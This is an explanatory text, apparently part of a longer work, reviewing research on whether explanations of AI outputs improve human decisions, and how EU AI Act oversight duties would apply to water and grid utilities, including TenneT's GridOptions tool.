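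### Whether expertise protects the reader

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 compared how primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. Some participants got only an AI's prediction, and others also got a written explanation from a language model or pictures of similar conditions. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the results.

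Written explanations made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, their accuracy improved by 13.4%, more than with the other kinds of help. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1%, compared with 14.6% when they saw only the prediction. They also often became more confident in wrong answers.

If these figures are percentage points relative to unaided accuracy, advice with an explanation helps lay people on average only when the AI is right more than about 61% of the time, which is 21.1/(13.4 + 21.1). The warnings from Cincinnati's neural network were right about 41% of the time. Effects on skin diagnoses may not carry over to sewers, but an agency should still know its model's precision before it adds persuasive text to every alarm.

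The physicians were harder to mislead, apparently because of their expertise. They resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgment, and their confidence matched their accuracy better when they had explanations. But the explanations did not make them more accurate than the prediction alone did. Their diagnoses improved by 17.7% with an explanation and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

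At MIT Solve, by contrast, rationales affected experts and non-experts alike. The loose definition of "expert" or the pace of the work may explain this. It may also be that expertise helps mainly when the evidence is in front of the reader. A physician who reads about an irregular border can check the photograph, but someone who has reviewed hundreds of proposals still can't look up whether one is original enough.

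The participants in these experiments were proposal screeners, students, physicians and members of the public, not people who ran infrastructure, and most made their decisions in a single session. An engineer would have knowledge that most of them lacked, but she can't see the pipe under Mill Street as a physician sees a lesion. She can check the repair records if an explanation says that the main has broken twice since 2020, but even her expertise won't help her check a claim that the pipe's "overall profile suggests elevated risk", because it contains no specific fact.

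## Testing whether people understand a model

Researchers rarely test explanations on the people who would use them at work. One of the few tests involved three professional fraud analysts who review suspicious online orders. Like the pipe engineer, they know their field, receive a score from a model and decide which cases to act on. An early study suggested that explanations improved their decisions, but the benefit disappeared when researchers repeated the study under conditions closer to the real job.

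### The first study of the fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of fraud analysts at an online retailer. A model scores each order for risk, and the analysts review the orders it cannot classify with confidence. In the study, they accepted or declined these orders in three stages. For the first 200 orders, they saw only the order's details. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. For the last 900, they saw the details, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a similar method called TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed the six most influential inputs, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

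The analysts made the right decision on 62.0% of orders with the details alone, 51.0% with the score, and between 56.5% and 59.7% with an explanation. Half of the orders were fraudulent, so 51.0% is little better than chance. The explanations seemed to restore at least half of the accuracy lost with the score.

Some of that benefit may have been due to chance. Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant, although the paper on the repeat study calls it significant.

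### Closer to the real job

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same three analysts. Four of the first paper's authors took part. The researchers made these changes:

| | First study | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders that were fraudulent | 50%, set by the researchers | 15%, the actual rate |
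| Analysts' options | Accept or decline | Accept, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main measures | Share of correct decisions, time | Revenue lost through wrong decisions, time |
| Orders in each condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Fake explanations for comparison | None | Random and irrelevant ones |

The random explanations listed inputs that had nothing to do with the score for that order. The irrelevant ones listed facts such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address. If these worked as well as the SHAP explanations, any benefit from the SHAP explanations could not come from their content.

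| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per order | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% |
| With a random explanation | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% |
| With an irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% |

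The score made the analysts much faster, but adding an explanation slowed them down again, significantly so for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. These times include ten minutes for each order that an analyst passed to a senior colleague. Adding an explanation did not reduce the revenue lost, and none of the differences in revenue lost were statistically significant.

The explanations made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with a real explanation. But they still passed about as many orders to senior colleagues. With the fake explanations, they were less confident and rated the information as poorer, but their decisions were no worse.

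The study can't rule out a small benefit or harm because it had only three analysts. They were the organisation's only fraud analysts, and a utility running a similar test will often have only a few engineers to recruit. All three went through the stages in the same order, so practice may have affected the results. But practice should have made them faster, and they slowed down when the explanations appeared. Some of them checked the explanations more carefully than they might have at work, which could account for part of the delay.

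The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change removed the benefit that appeared in the first study, or whether that benefit was real.

### Why the share of correct decisions can mislead

Accepting every order in the repeat study would have been correct about 85% of the time, a higher share than the analysts achieved in any condition. It would also have let every fraud through. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer:

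$$\text{revenue lost}=\frac{\text{cost of wrong decisions}}{\text{revenue if every decision were right}}$$

They estimated that a genuine $100 order is worth $400 to the retailer, counting the customer's future purchases. Blocking it costs only $80 on average, because most customers pay another way or come back later. Accepting a fraudulent $100 order costs $300.

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 orders of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. The retailer can earn at most 85 × $400, or $34,000. If the analyst misses seven frauds and blocks ten genuine orders, she is right 83% of the time and loses 7 × $300 + 10 × $80 = $2,900, or 8.5% of that maximum. A colleague who accepts every order is right 85% of the time but loses 15 × $300 = $4,500, or 13.2%.

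The costs are partly guesses, so the researchers repeated the calculation with many other values and still found no significant differences between conditions. A water utility would have to make a similar guess about the cost of leaving a lead pipe in the ground. Reporting only the share of correct decisions would not avoid the guess, because it treats a missed lead pipe as if it cost the same as a wasted dig.

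### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests of explanations by how close they come to real use:

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People who do the job | The real task, or part of it | The repeat study of fraud analysts |
| Human-grounded | Often members of the public | A simplified task | The apartment-price experiments |
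| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A calculation takes the place of a test on people | The deletion test in Cincinnati |

Tests without people are cheap, and they can show that an explanation is unfaithful to the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate after experiments on people have shown that such a test measures something useful. Even if a chart scores well on a deletion test, an engineer may not understand it.

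For tests on real tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the software's explanation with one a person wrote. For the pipe under Mill Street, a colleague might write, "Two of the three breaks were a contractor's fault." If engineers decide better with such notes than with SHAP charts, the utility has learned that its charts lack useful information, such as the cause of past breaks.

### Six measures

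Researchers who do test people measure different things, and an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another:

| Measure | What the engineer does | How to score it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding | Rates how well she understands the model | Average rating | Whether she is right |
| Simulation test | Predicts the model's output for a new pipe | Share she predicts correctly | Whether she would notice a bad output |
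| What-if question | Says how a change to a pipe's record would change the output | Run the model on the changed record | Whether the real pipe would behave that way |
| Error detection | Points out mistakes in the data or the output | Share of mistakes she finds, and of sound cases she doubts | Kinds of mistake that the test left out |
| Reliance | Accepts or rejects each output | Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs | What she would have decided alone |
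| Decision quality | Makes the decision itself | Cost of her mistakes, and time | Why she decided well or badly |

A simulation test should contain roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged pipes, or someone who always answers "not flagged" will do well. Some participants should take it without an explanation, for comparison.

What-if questions can reveal misunderstandings that a chart encourages. The SHAP chart for Mill Street attributes five of the 11 percentage points to the pipe's age. An engineer who reads the chart as a sum would expect the model to predict 6% if the age were unknown, but the correct answer is 4%. Her mistake would show that she had missed the interaction between age and material, even if she could recite the chart.

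A test of error detection should count both the mistakes an engineer catches and the correct predictions the engineer wrongly doubts, because someone who doubts every prediction will catch every mistake. The apartment-price experiments showed that a simulation test, in which people predict the model's output, can't replace a test of error detection.

### The illusion of understanding

People tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated things, so asking engineers whether they understand a model can be an unreliable test, though it is the easiest to run. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth. In their experiments, people lowered their ratings of their own knowledge after trying to explain how a device worked.

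Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion among people who used SHAP. Their participants, 107 online and 40 under supervision, saw a table of loan applications with a model's estimate of each applicant's risk of default. Shading showed how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants could also invent applicants and see what the model predicted. They rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the inputs:

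| When they rated their understanding | Online | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | Not asked |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding, but most people's ratings fell after the test results. On average, participants answered 2.7 questions correctly online and 2.9 under supervision, compared with 1.9 expected from guessing. By the end, 72% of the online group and 63% of the supervised group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The online group's average rating fell below its starting point.

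The test was strict, since most questions required people to choose the correct 20-point range for a risk, and a near miss counted as wrong. Everyone who took it had seen the explanations, so it can't show whether SHAP improved their understanding. The results showed that people had learned less than they thought. They didn't notice this just from answering the questions, so a utility that tests its engineers should also show them their results.

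People can also rate their own understanding highly when the explanation is wrong. In the heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues, 59% of people said they understood the AI when the heatmaps were fully correct. That fell to 37% when the heatmaps overlapped with the correct part by only 55%. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) examined systems that answer questions about pictures. When a limitation with colour caused wrong answers, people rated the systems as more competent if they also saw an explanation, though the ratings remained low.

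People's ratings of their own understanding can also understate what they have learned. In *Better Together?* (2024), a study of people new to AI, most participants rated their understanding the same before and after seeing explanations, but said in conversation that they now understood more. The explanations had shown them how much there was to know, so they judged themselves by a higher standard the second time.

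Confidence in a particular decision may be more informative than a general rating of understanding. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that people's confidence matched their accuracy fairly well on average. The fraud analysts' confidence did not match their accuracy, because it rose when they were given explanations while their decisions stayed the same.

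### When the test task differs from the job

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simulation test with the decision it was supposed to represent. People looked at photographs of meals, and a simulated AI predicted whether the fat content was above a certain level. The AI was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

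In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw explanations. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds:

| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted more when predicting the AI | 58% | 42% |
| Trusted more when judging the meal | 35% | 65% |
| AI's decisions predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
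| Meals judged correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People scored the same on the simulation test with both explanations, so the scores did not indicate that people would catch more errors when shown similar meals. People who judged the meals themselves trusted the ingredient lists more, although they were more likely to follow bad advice when shown the lists. The people in the simulation test did prefer the more useful explanation, but a designer could not have known from the test that it was more useful.

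Buçinca and colleagues suggest that effort explains the difference. Someone who has to predict the AI's answer must study its explanation, but someone judging a meal can just glance at the advice. Engineers with a list of pipes to get through are more like the person judging a meal, so a test that makes them study every chart will probably overestimate how much they use charts at work.

Interviews can have the same effect. When the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the meals, eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the simulation test had. The researchers suspect that talking made them think harder about the explanations. The two experts in Cincinnati also discussed their charts with researchers, and staff on a night shift might give the charts much less attention.

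The participants were members of the public judging photographs, so the result about similar meals may not apply to pipes. The researchers did repeat both experiments and got the same main results.

### Two groups with the same score

Even the right task can give a misleading result if the researchers report only one number. Suppose two groups of engineers review 40 yes-or-no cases, and the model is right about 30 of them. The groups respond to its outputs like this:

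| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 27 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Overreliance | 80% | 20% |
| Underreliance | 10% | 30% |
| Correct decisions | 27 + 2 = 29 | 21 + 8 = 29 |

In a yes-or-no case, rejecting a wrong output gives the right answer, so both groups make 29 correct decisions, one fewer than the model would have made alone. Group A follows the model almost regardless of whether it is right, while Group B rejects too many correct outputs.

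Group B is much better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If Group A had accepted the same number of outputs at random, it would have made 27.5 correct decisions on average, so its judgment added only 1.5. Group B would have averaged 21.5 at random, so its judgment added 7.5. Group B could beat the model by accepting two more of the right outputs, and evidence of how often the model is right might persuade it to do so. Group A needs help spotting errors, and that evidence could make it trust the model even more.

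Which group does less damage depends on how much harm each kind of mistake causes. Suppose the cases are water pipes, every model error is a lead pipe labeled copper, and every correct output that people reject is a copper pipe labeled copper. Group A leaves eight lead pipes in the ground and digs up three copper ones. Group B leaves two lead pipes and digs up nine copper ones. At Flint's cost of $2,500 per wasted dig, Group B spends $15,000 more on wasted digs but finds six more lead pipes, which most residents would consider worth the money.

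The fraud results follow a similar pattern. The analysts made the largest share of correct decisions with LIME but also lost the most revenue with it, although neither difference from the score alone was statistically significant.

### How often researchers test people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched a decade of research and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. The researchers read those 253 papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

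The true share is probably higher, because a paper that tested people but described it differently in its abstract would not have been among the 253. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five involved real users, nearly 30 times the rate they found. The two counts cover different sets of papers, but both show that most researchers who propose an explanation don't test whether it helps anyone understand the model.

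Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not say how many people took part, and others tested only two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, which again measures self-rated understanding. Suh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which experts greatly overestimated their understanding of methods they had helped create. A utility should therefore not rely on the engineers who helped design its charts to judge whether the charts are clear.

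### What the combined evidence says about explanations

Researchers hoped that a person and an AI would do better together than either would alone, which *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) calls complementary performance. None of the earlier studies of explanations it reviewed showed this, and in each the AI would have done better without the person.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have produced similar results. Max Schemmer and colleagues reported in 2022 that people decided better with an AI and its explanations than on their own, but no better than with the AI's predictions alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and explanations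 made no clear difference.

These are averages over very different tasks, and explanations help in some of them, such as the largest mazes and the law-school logic questions. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) suggests that the average is so close to zero because explanations tend to make people trust an AI whether or not it is right. That trust improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person and harms them when it is less accurate, so experiments can produce opposite results even if no explanation helped people judge the advice. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, describes an experiment in which explanations made decisions worse when the AI was wrong.

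A person may be worth keeping in the decision even when the person and the AI together do worse than the AI alone. An official may have to take responsibility for the decision, or may know something that the model's records leave out. But a utility can't assume that an explanation will make up for the accuracy lost when a person overrules the model.

### A test for five engineers

A utility with five engineers could run a small application-grounded test in an afternoon. Each engineer would review 20 pipes, ten with an explanation and ten without:

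1. Someone outside the test picks past cases whose outcomes the utility knows and the model has not trained on. Breaks should be about as common as in the engineers' normal work.
2. That person plants an error in copies of two records in each set of ten, such as a wrong installation year or a break that belongs to another street. The model then runs on the altered records, so the error affects both the score and the explanation.
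3. The engineer records her decision for each pipe before she sees the score and again afterwards, and notes anything in the data that looks wrong.
4. For ten pipes she then reads the explanation. For the other ten she takes a second look at the record for the same length of time. In both cases she records her final decision and any new doubts.
5. The organiser counts the planted errors she found, the sound records she doubted, the right and wrong outputs she accepted, and the cost of her wrong decisions, then goes through the results with her.

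The second look matters because people may find errors just by spending longer on a record. Some engineers should see a pipe with an explanation and others should see the same pipe without one, so that easy pipes don't make the explanation seem more helpful than it is. The engineers should not know how many errors there are. Even so, they may be more alert than usual, so the test will probably overestimate how many errors they catch at work.

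If five engineers each review two planted errors with an explanation, the test covers ten errors in total. If they catch eight, the 95% interval for their long-run catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. At a rate of 44%, they would catch eight or more only 2.5% of the time, and at 97%, eight or fewer only about 2.5% of the time. The utility can't tell from this result whether its engineers miss half of such errors or hardly any.

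The comparison is just as uncertain. If the engineers catch only five of the ten errors without an explanation, the explanation seems to have raised the rate from 50% to 80%. But even if the explanation had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in three.

These calculations also treat the ten answers as independent, although each engineer gave two of them. A careful engineer will tend to catch both errors and a hurried one to miss both. Giving each engineer more errors therefore helps less than it seems to. If *m* is the number of answers from each engineer and *ρ* is the correlation between them, *n* answers are worth only about

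$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.2, the five engineers' 50 answers are worth about 18.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested language models as substitutes for the participants in earlier experiments on explanations. In one of two tasks on reliance, the models were already so accurate without advice that they represented those participants poorly. Using language models instead of recruiting more engineers may cause the same problem, since a model may be trained on text about thousands of pipes, while an engineer may know pipes from digging up a few hundred.

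It would be better for several utilities to run the same test and combine their results. Distinguishing an 80% rate from a 50% rate takes roughly 40 independent answers in each condition, or about four utilities of this size, and somewhat more after accounting for repeated answers. A vendor that sells the same software to hundreds of utilities could easily organise this.

If a single utility plants ten errors and its engineers catch none, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs only from zero to about 31%. Even this small test would show the utility that it can't count on its engineers to catch such errors, however clear they say the explanations are.

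## European human oversight rules and the power grid

Some utilities in the European Union will soon have less freedom than those in the earlier cases to decide how much to explain and whether to test anyone's understanding. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in its Annex III. Point 2 covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interpret its output and overrule it.

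These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The law firm McCann FitzGerald advises infrastructure operators in its briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that the substance of the duties has not changed.

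### Duties of the provider and the deployer

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A grid company that builds a tool for its own control room is both provider and deployer.

| Article | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. Supply instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks |
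| 14 | Provider, partly through measures that the deployer carries out | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months |

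Article 13 mostly covers information about the system as a whole. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, but they need to cover its ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so a provider could comply without including any SHAP charts. The choice of accuracy measure matters because a figure for overall accuracy would have hidden that most of the Cincinnati network's warnings were false.

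Article 14 brings the psychological term "automation bias" into law, describing it as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. It mentions systems that give recommendations as a particular concern. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency, which is a weaker requirement than enabling them to resist it, since an engineer can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong installation year. The article doesn't mention underreliance, which was the problem in Flint, but its requirement that overseers can interpret the output correctly arguably covers it.

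Article 26 is stricter about staff than the Act's general rule on training. Legal 500 notes that, since the Omnibus, organisations must support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee any specific level. The overseers of a high-risk system must still have the "necessary" competence, though the Act doesn't define how much that is.

### Why residents can't demand an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. But the article excludes the infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III.

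The Act does not give a reason. The most likely one is that the right was designed for decisions about individuals, such as refusing a loan, and a water-pressure monitor makes no such decisions. Infrastructure systems are also exempt from the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which fits this reading. Security may be another reason, since a detailed account of how a grid protects itself could help an attacker. Providers register these systems with national authorities instead of in the EU-wide database.

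Neither reason works well for a repair list. A model that ranks streets for new pipes affects particular households, and telling a resident that her street ranks low because its main is only ten years old would hardly endanger the network. Article 86 gives her no right to that explanation, though she may have other routes, such as a freedom of information request.

### What counts as a safety component

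These duties apply only if the system counts as a "safety component". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this term narrowly. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would injure people or damage property. Systems that only inform staff or improve efficiency don't qualify. The government must also have designated the organisation using the system as a critical entity, so the same software could be high-risk at one water company and not at another.

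The draft includes examples on both sides of the line:

| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Sensor that monitors water pressure | Yes |
| Prediction of sewer overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Detection of heavy objects on weak bridges | Yes |
| Detection of anomalies to support decisions on grid stability | Yes |
| Warning to a grid control centre of a possible outage | No |
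| Prediction of maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No |

A European version of the Cincinnati network could therefore be high-risk if the overflows threatened drinking water. Flint's model probably would not be, because lead pipes poison people but do not threaten the integrity of the network. Con Edison's manhole ranking is harder to classify. The Commission counts detecting the need for maintenance as a safety function if neglecting the work could directly lead to physical harm, as it could with manhole fires. But it excludes predictive maintenance in its gas and road examples, on the grounds that other safety measures remain in place.

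The draft is also inconsistent about software that the infrastructure can run without. The Commission treats the bridge detector as high-risk and describes it as an additional safeguard, like an emergency button, that isn't needed for managing the bridge. In its road maintenance example, the Commission gives the road system's ability to function without the software as a reason for not treating the software as high-risk.

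The Commission's treatment of human involvement has a similar problem. It states that adding a human decision maker doesn't change whether a system is high-risk, because oversight is a duty that follows from the classification. Yet it excludes the outage warning from the high-risk category partly because the software doesn't act by itself and only gives the control centre more options. It adds that a false warning would not create an outage. That is true, but the software could also miss an outage, and operators who have come to rely on its warnings may look less carefully on a day when none arrives.

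The Commission could still change these examples. It had not adopted the final guidelines by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500, and the draft predates the Omnibus, which revised the legal definition. According to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, the revision excludes systems used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or general assistance. But the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* is broader than the Commission's test, because it still includes components whose failure endangers people or property, even if protecting them is not the component's function.

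### GridOptions and the congestion problem

GridOptions is a decision-support tool at TenneT, the company that runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based tool of its kind in a transmission operator's control room. One of the paper's authors works at TenneT.

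The tool helps operators deal with congestion, which occurs when a line would have to carry more power than it safely can. Operators can't simply tell the power to take another line. It divides among the available routes according to their reactance, a measure of how strongly each line opposes the flow. If two parallel lines have reactances *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> and carry a total of *P*, the flow on the first is approximately

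$$P_1=P\,\frac{X_2}{X_1+X_2}$$

Suppose 900 megawatts must travel over a northern and a southern line, and the southern one has twice the reactance. The northern line will carry 600 megawatts. If its limit is 580 megawatts, it will be overloaded, even if the southern line has plenty of room.

An operator can pay power stations to change their output, which is expensive, or open and close switches to change how the lines connect. If a switch connects a third route with six times the northern line's reactance, the northern line's share falls to 540 megawatts, which is within its limit. But the operator must also check what would happen if a line failed. If the northern line failed, the southern one would have to carry 675 megawatts and the new route 225. An overload then could cause further failures and, in the worst case, a large blackout.

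A national grid has far too many combinations of switch settings for a person to try them all. GridOptions searches for combinations that would relieve congestion forecast for the next 24 hours and offers the operator several plans. It rates plans on how well they keep the grid within its limits and how complicated they are to carry out, and looks for plans with different strengths. A plan is worth discarding if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The tool also looks for plans that work differently, so that the operator doesn't get several versions of the same one.

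The display lets operators compare the advantages and disadvantages of each plan. They then choose a plan, or none, and carry out the switching themselves. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call this "AI-assisted full human control". It follows an approach called evaluative AI, in which software offers evidence for and against several options instead of a recommendation to accept or reject. The researchers write that this reduces both overreliance and underreliance on the software, but they report no experiment that measured either in operators.

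The first version also lacks a measure of uncertainty, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues say it still needs. An invented set of plans shows why. The last two columns give the chance that the busiest line exceeds 100% of its limit, if forecast errors follow a bell curve:

| Plan | Switching actions | Forecast load on busiest line | Chance of overload, standard error of 3 points | Chance of overload, standard error of 6 points |
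|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 98% | 25% | 37% |
| 2 | 3 | 91% | 0.1% | 7% |
| 3 | 6 | 84% | Almost zero | 0.4% |

As with the levee, the best choice can depend on the standard error. An operator who sees only the number of actions and the forecast load could reasonably choose Plan 1, and training in how to read the plans would not reveal Plan 1's risk of overload.

### Whether the Act would cover it

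GridOptions could be treated as high-risk because it is meant to prevent overloads that could end in a blackout. The Commission gives anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability as an example of a high-risk system, and a tool that proposes what to do about a problem seems closer to the decision than one that only detects it. A bad plan could also endanger people if an operator followed it, which may be enough to make the tool high-risk under the broader wording of the definition.

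But GridOptions resembles the outage warning more closely. It is used to plan ahead, gives operators more options and doesn't operate any switches, and the operators can still use their other monitoring and simulation tools. Under the current draft, it would probably fall outside the rules. That could change if TenneT let it carry out plans automatically, or if operators could no longer manage congestion without it.

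A high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Dutch state owns TenneT, but that doesn't necessarily make the company a public authority. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want to extend GridOptions to a larger area, more kinds of action and shorter time horizons, and to connect it with other control-room software. Any of these could count as a significant change. They say a comprehensive risk assessment, including the requirements of the AI Act, is still to come.

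If the tool is outside the category, Articles 13, 14 and 26 don't apply to it. That wouldn't make the grid any safer, but TenneT would have no duty under those articles to show that its operators can interpret the plans.

### How operators could show that they can interpret the plans

Leyli-abadi and colleagues don't report any study of how operators use GridOptions, and they write that the current version does not directly address learning or trust. The measures in the previous section would mostly apply, but a tool that offers several plans needs some additional tests.

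TenneT could replay past days in a simulator and list the plans in random order. If operators usually chose whichever plan came first, that would be good evidence of automation bias. The replays could also include days on which every plan was bad, perhaps because the grid data listed a line as available when it was out for maintenance. Showing operators several options may make them less likely to follow one blindly, but it may also lead them to assume that one of the options must be right. An operator who rejects all the plans and builds her own has shown that she can override the tool, which Article 14 requires her to be able to do.

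Operators can't currently enter their own plan in GridOptions and compare it with the others. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest adding this feature to help operators learn. It would also make testing easier, because operators could record a plan before seeing the tool's suggestions.

A grid suits this kind of test better than water pipes do, because engineers can use the actual weather and demand to calculate what each plan would have done to the grid, including plans the operator rejected. They can therefore check the answer to a question such as "which line will be closest to its limit if the northern line fails?" within minutes. The calculation should use independently checked grid data, or it will repeat any error in the data behind the plans.

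### The American-led guidance

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The guidance is not binding, but it has no high-risk threshold, so it is relevant to a maintenance model or a tool like GridOptions whatever the Commission decides.

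The agencies' main concern about explanation is that engineers can't easily diagnose errors in a model whose reasoning they can't follow. They advise training operators to interpret the model's outputs and check them against other information. For example, an operator could quickly check a pressure alarm by reading a separate gauge.

The agencies also pay more attention than the Act to what happens when the AI is unavailable. They warn that staff who depend on it may lose the skills to work without it, and recommend keeping those skills up. Article 14 requires that an overseer can stop the AI system, but stopping it helps little if the control room staff no longer know how to manage congestion by hand. However, a European regulator will be able to enforce Article 14, while no one can fine a utility for ignoring CISA's advice. Neither text sets a minimum score for operators' understanding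 of a model.

### Oversight without a test

In 2022, before the Act became law, the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies expect. He argued that requiring oversight can make matters worse, because it lets an agency justify using a flawed algorithm. He proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to produce evidence that their form of oversight works.

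In 2025, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with the causes of automation bias, which include where and how people use a system as well as its design. For example, a vendor can put a warning on the screen but can't control how many alarms an operator handles in a night shift. They also questioned whether a duty to make people aware of the bias is enough, and how anyone would enforce it.

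The Act's defenders can reasonably point out that Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and that the provider must assess its oversight measures in its technical documentation. A regulator could therefore reject a manual and a warning as insufficient. It would also be hard to write one test into a law that covers both exam marking and power grids. The Act leaves such detail to harmonised standards, and a provider that follows the relevant standard is presumed to comply. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves propose that these standards draw on research into automation bias.

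The standards are late, however. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest, including the work on human oversight, were still in development.

The answer to the critics therefore depends on a standard that doesn't exist yet. It could require providers to test representative operators on cases with known errors and report how many errors the operators catch with and without the explanation. Or it could require only a training plan and an attendance record. Meeting either standard might give a provider the presumption that it complies with Article 14, but only the test could reveal that operators accept bad plans.
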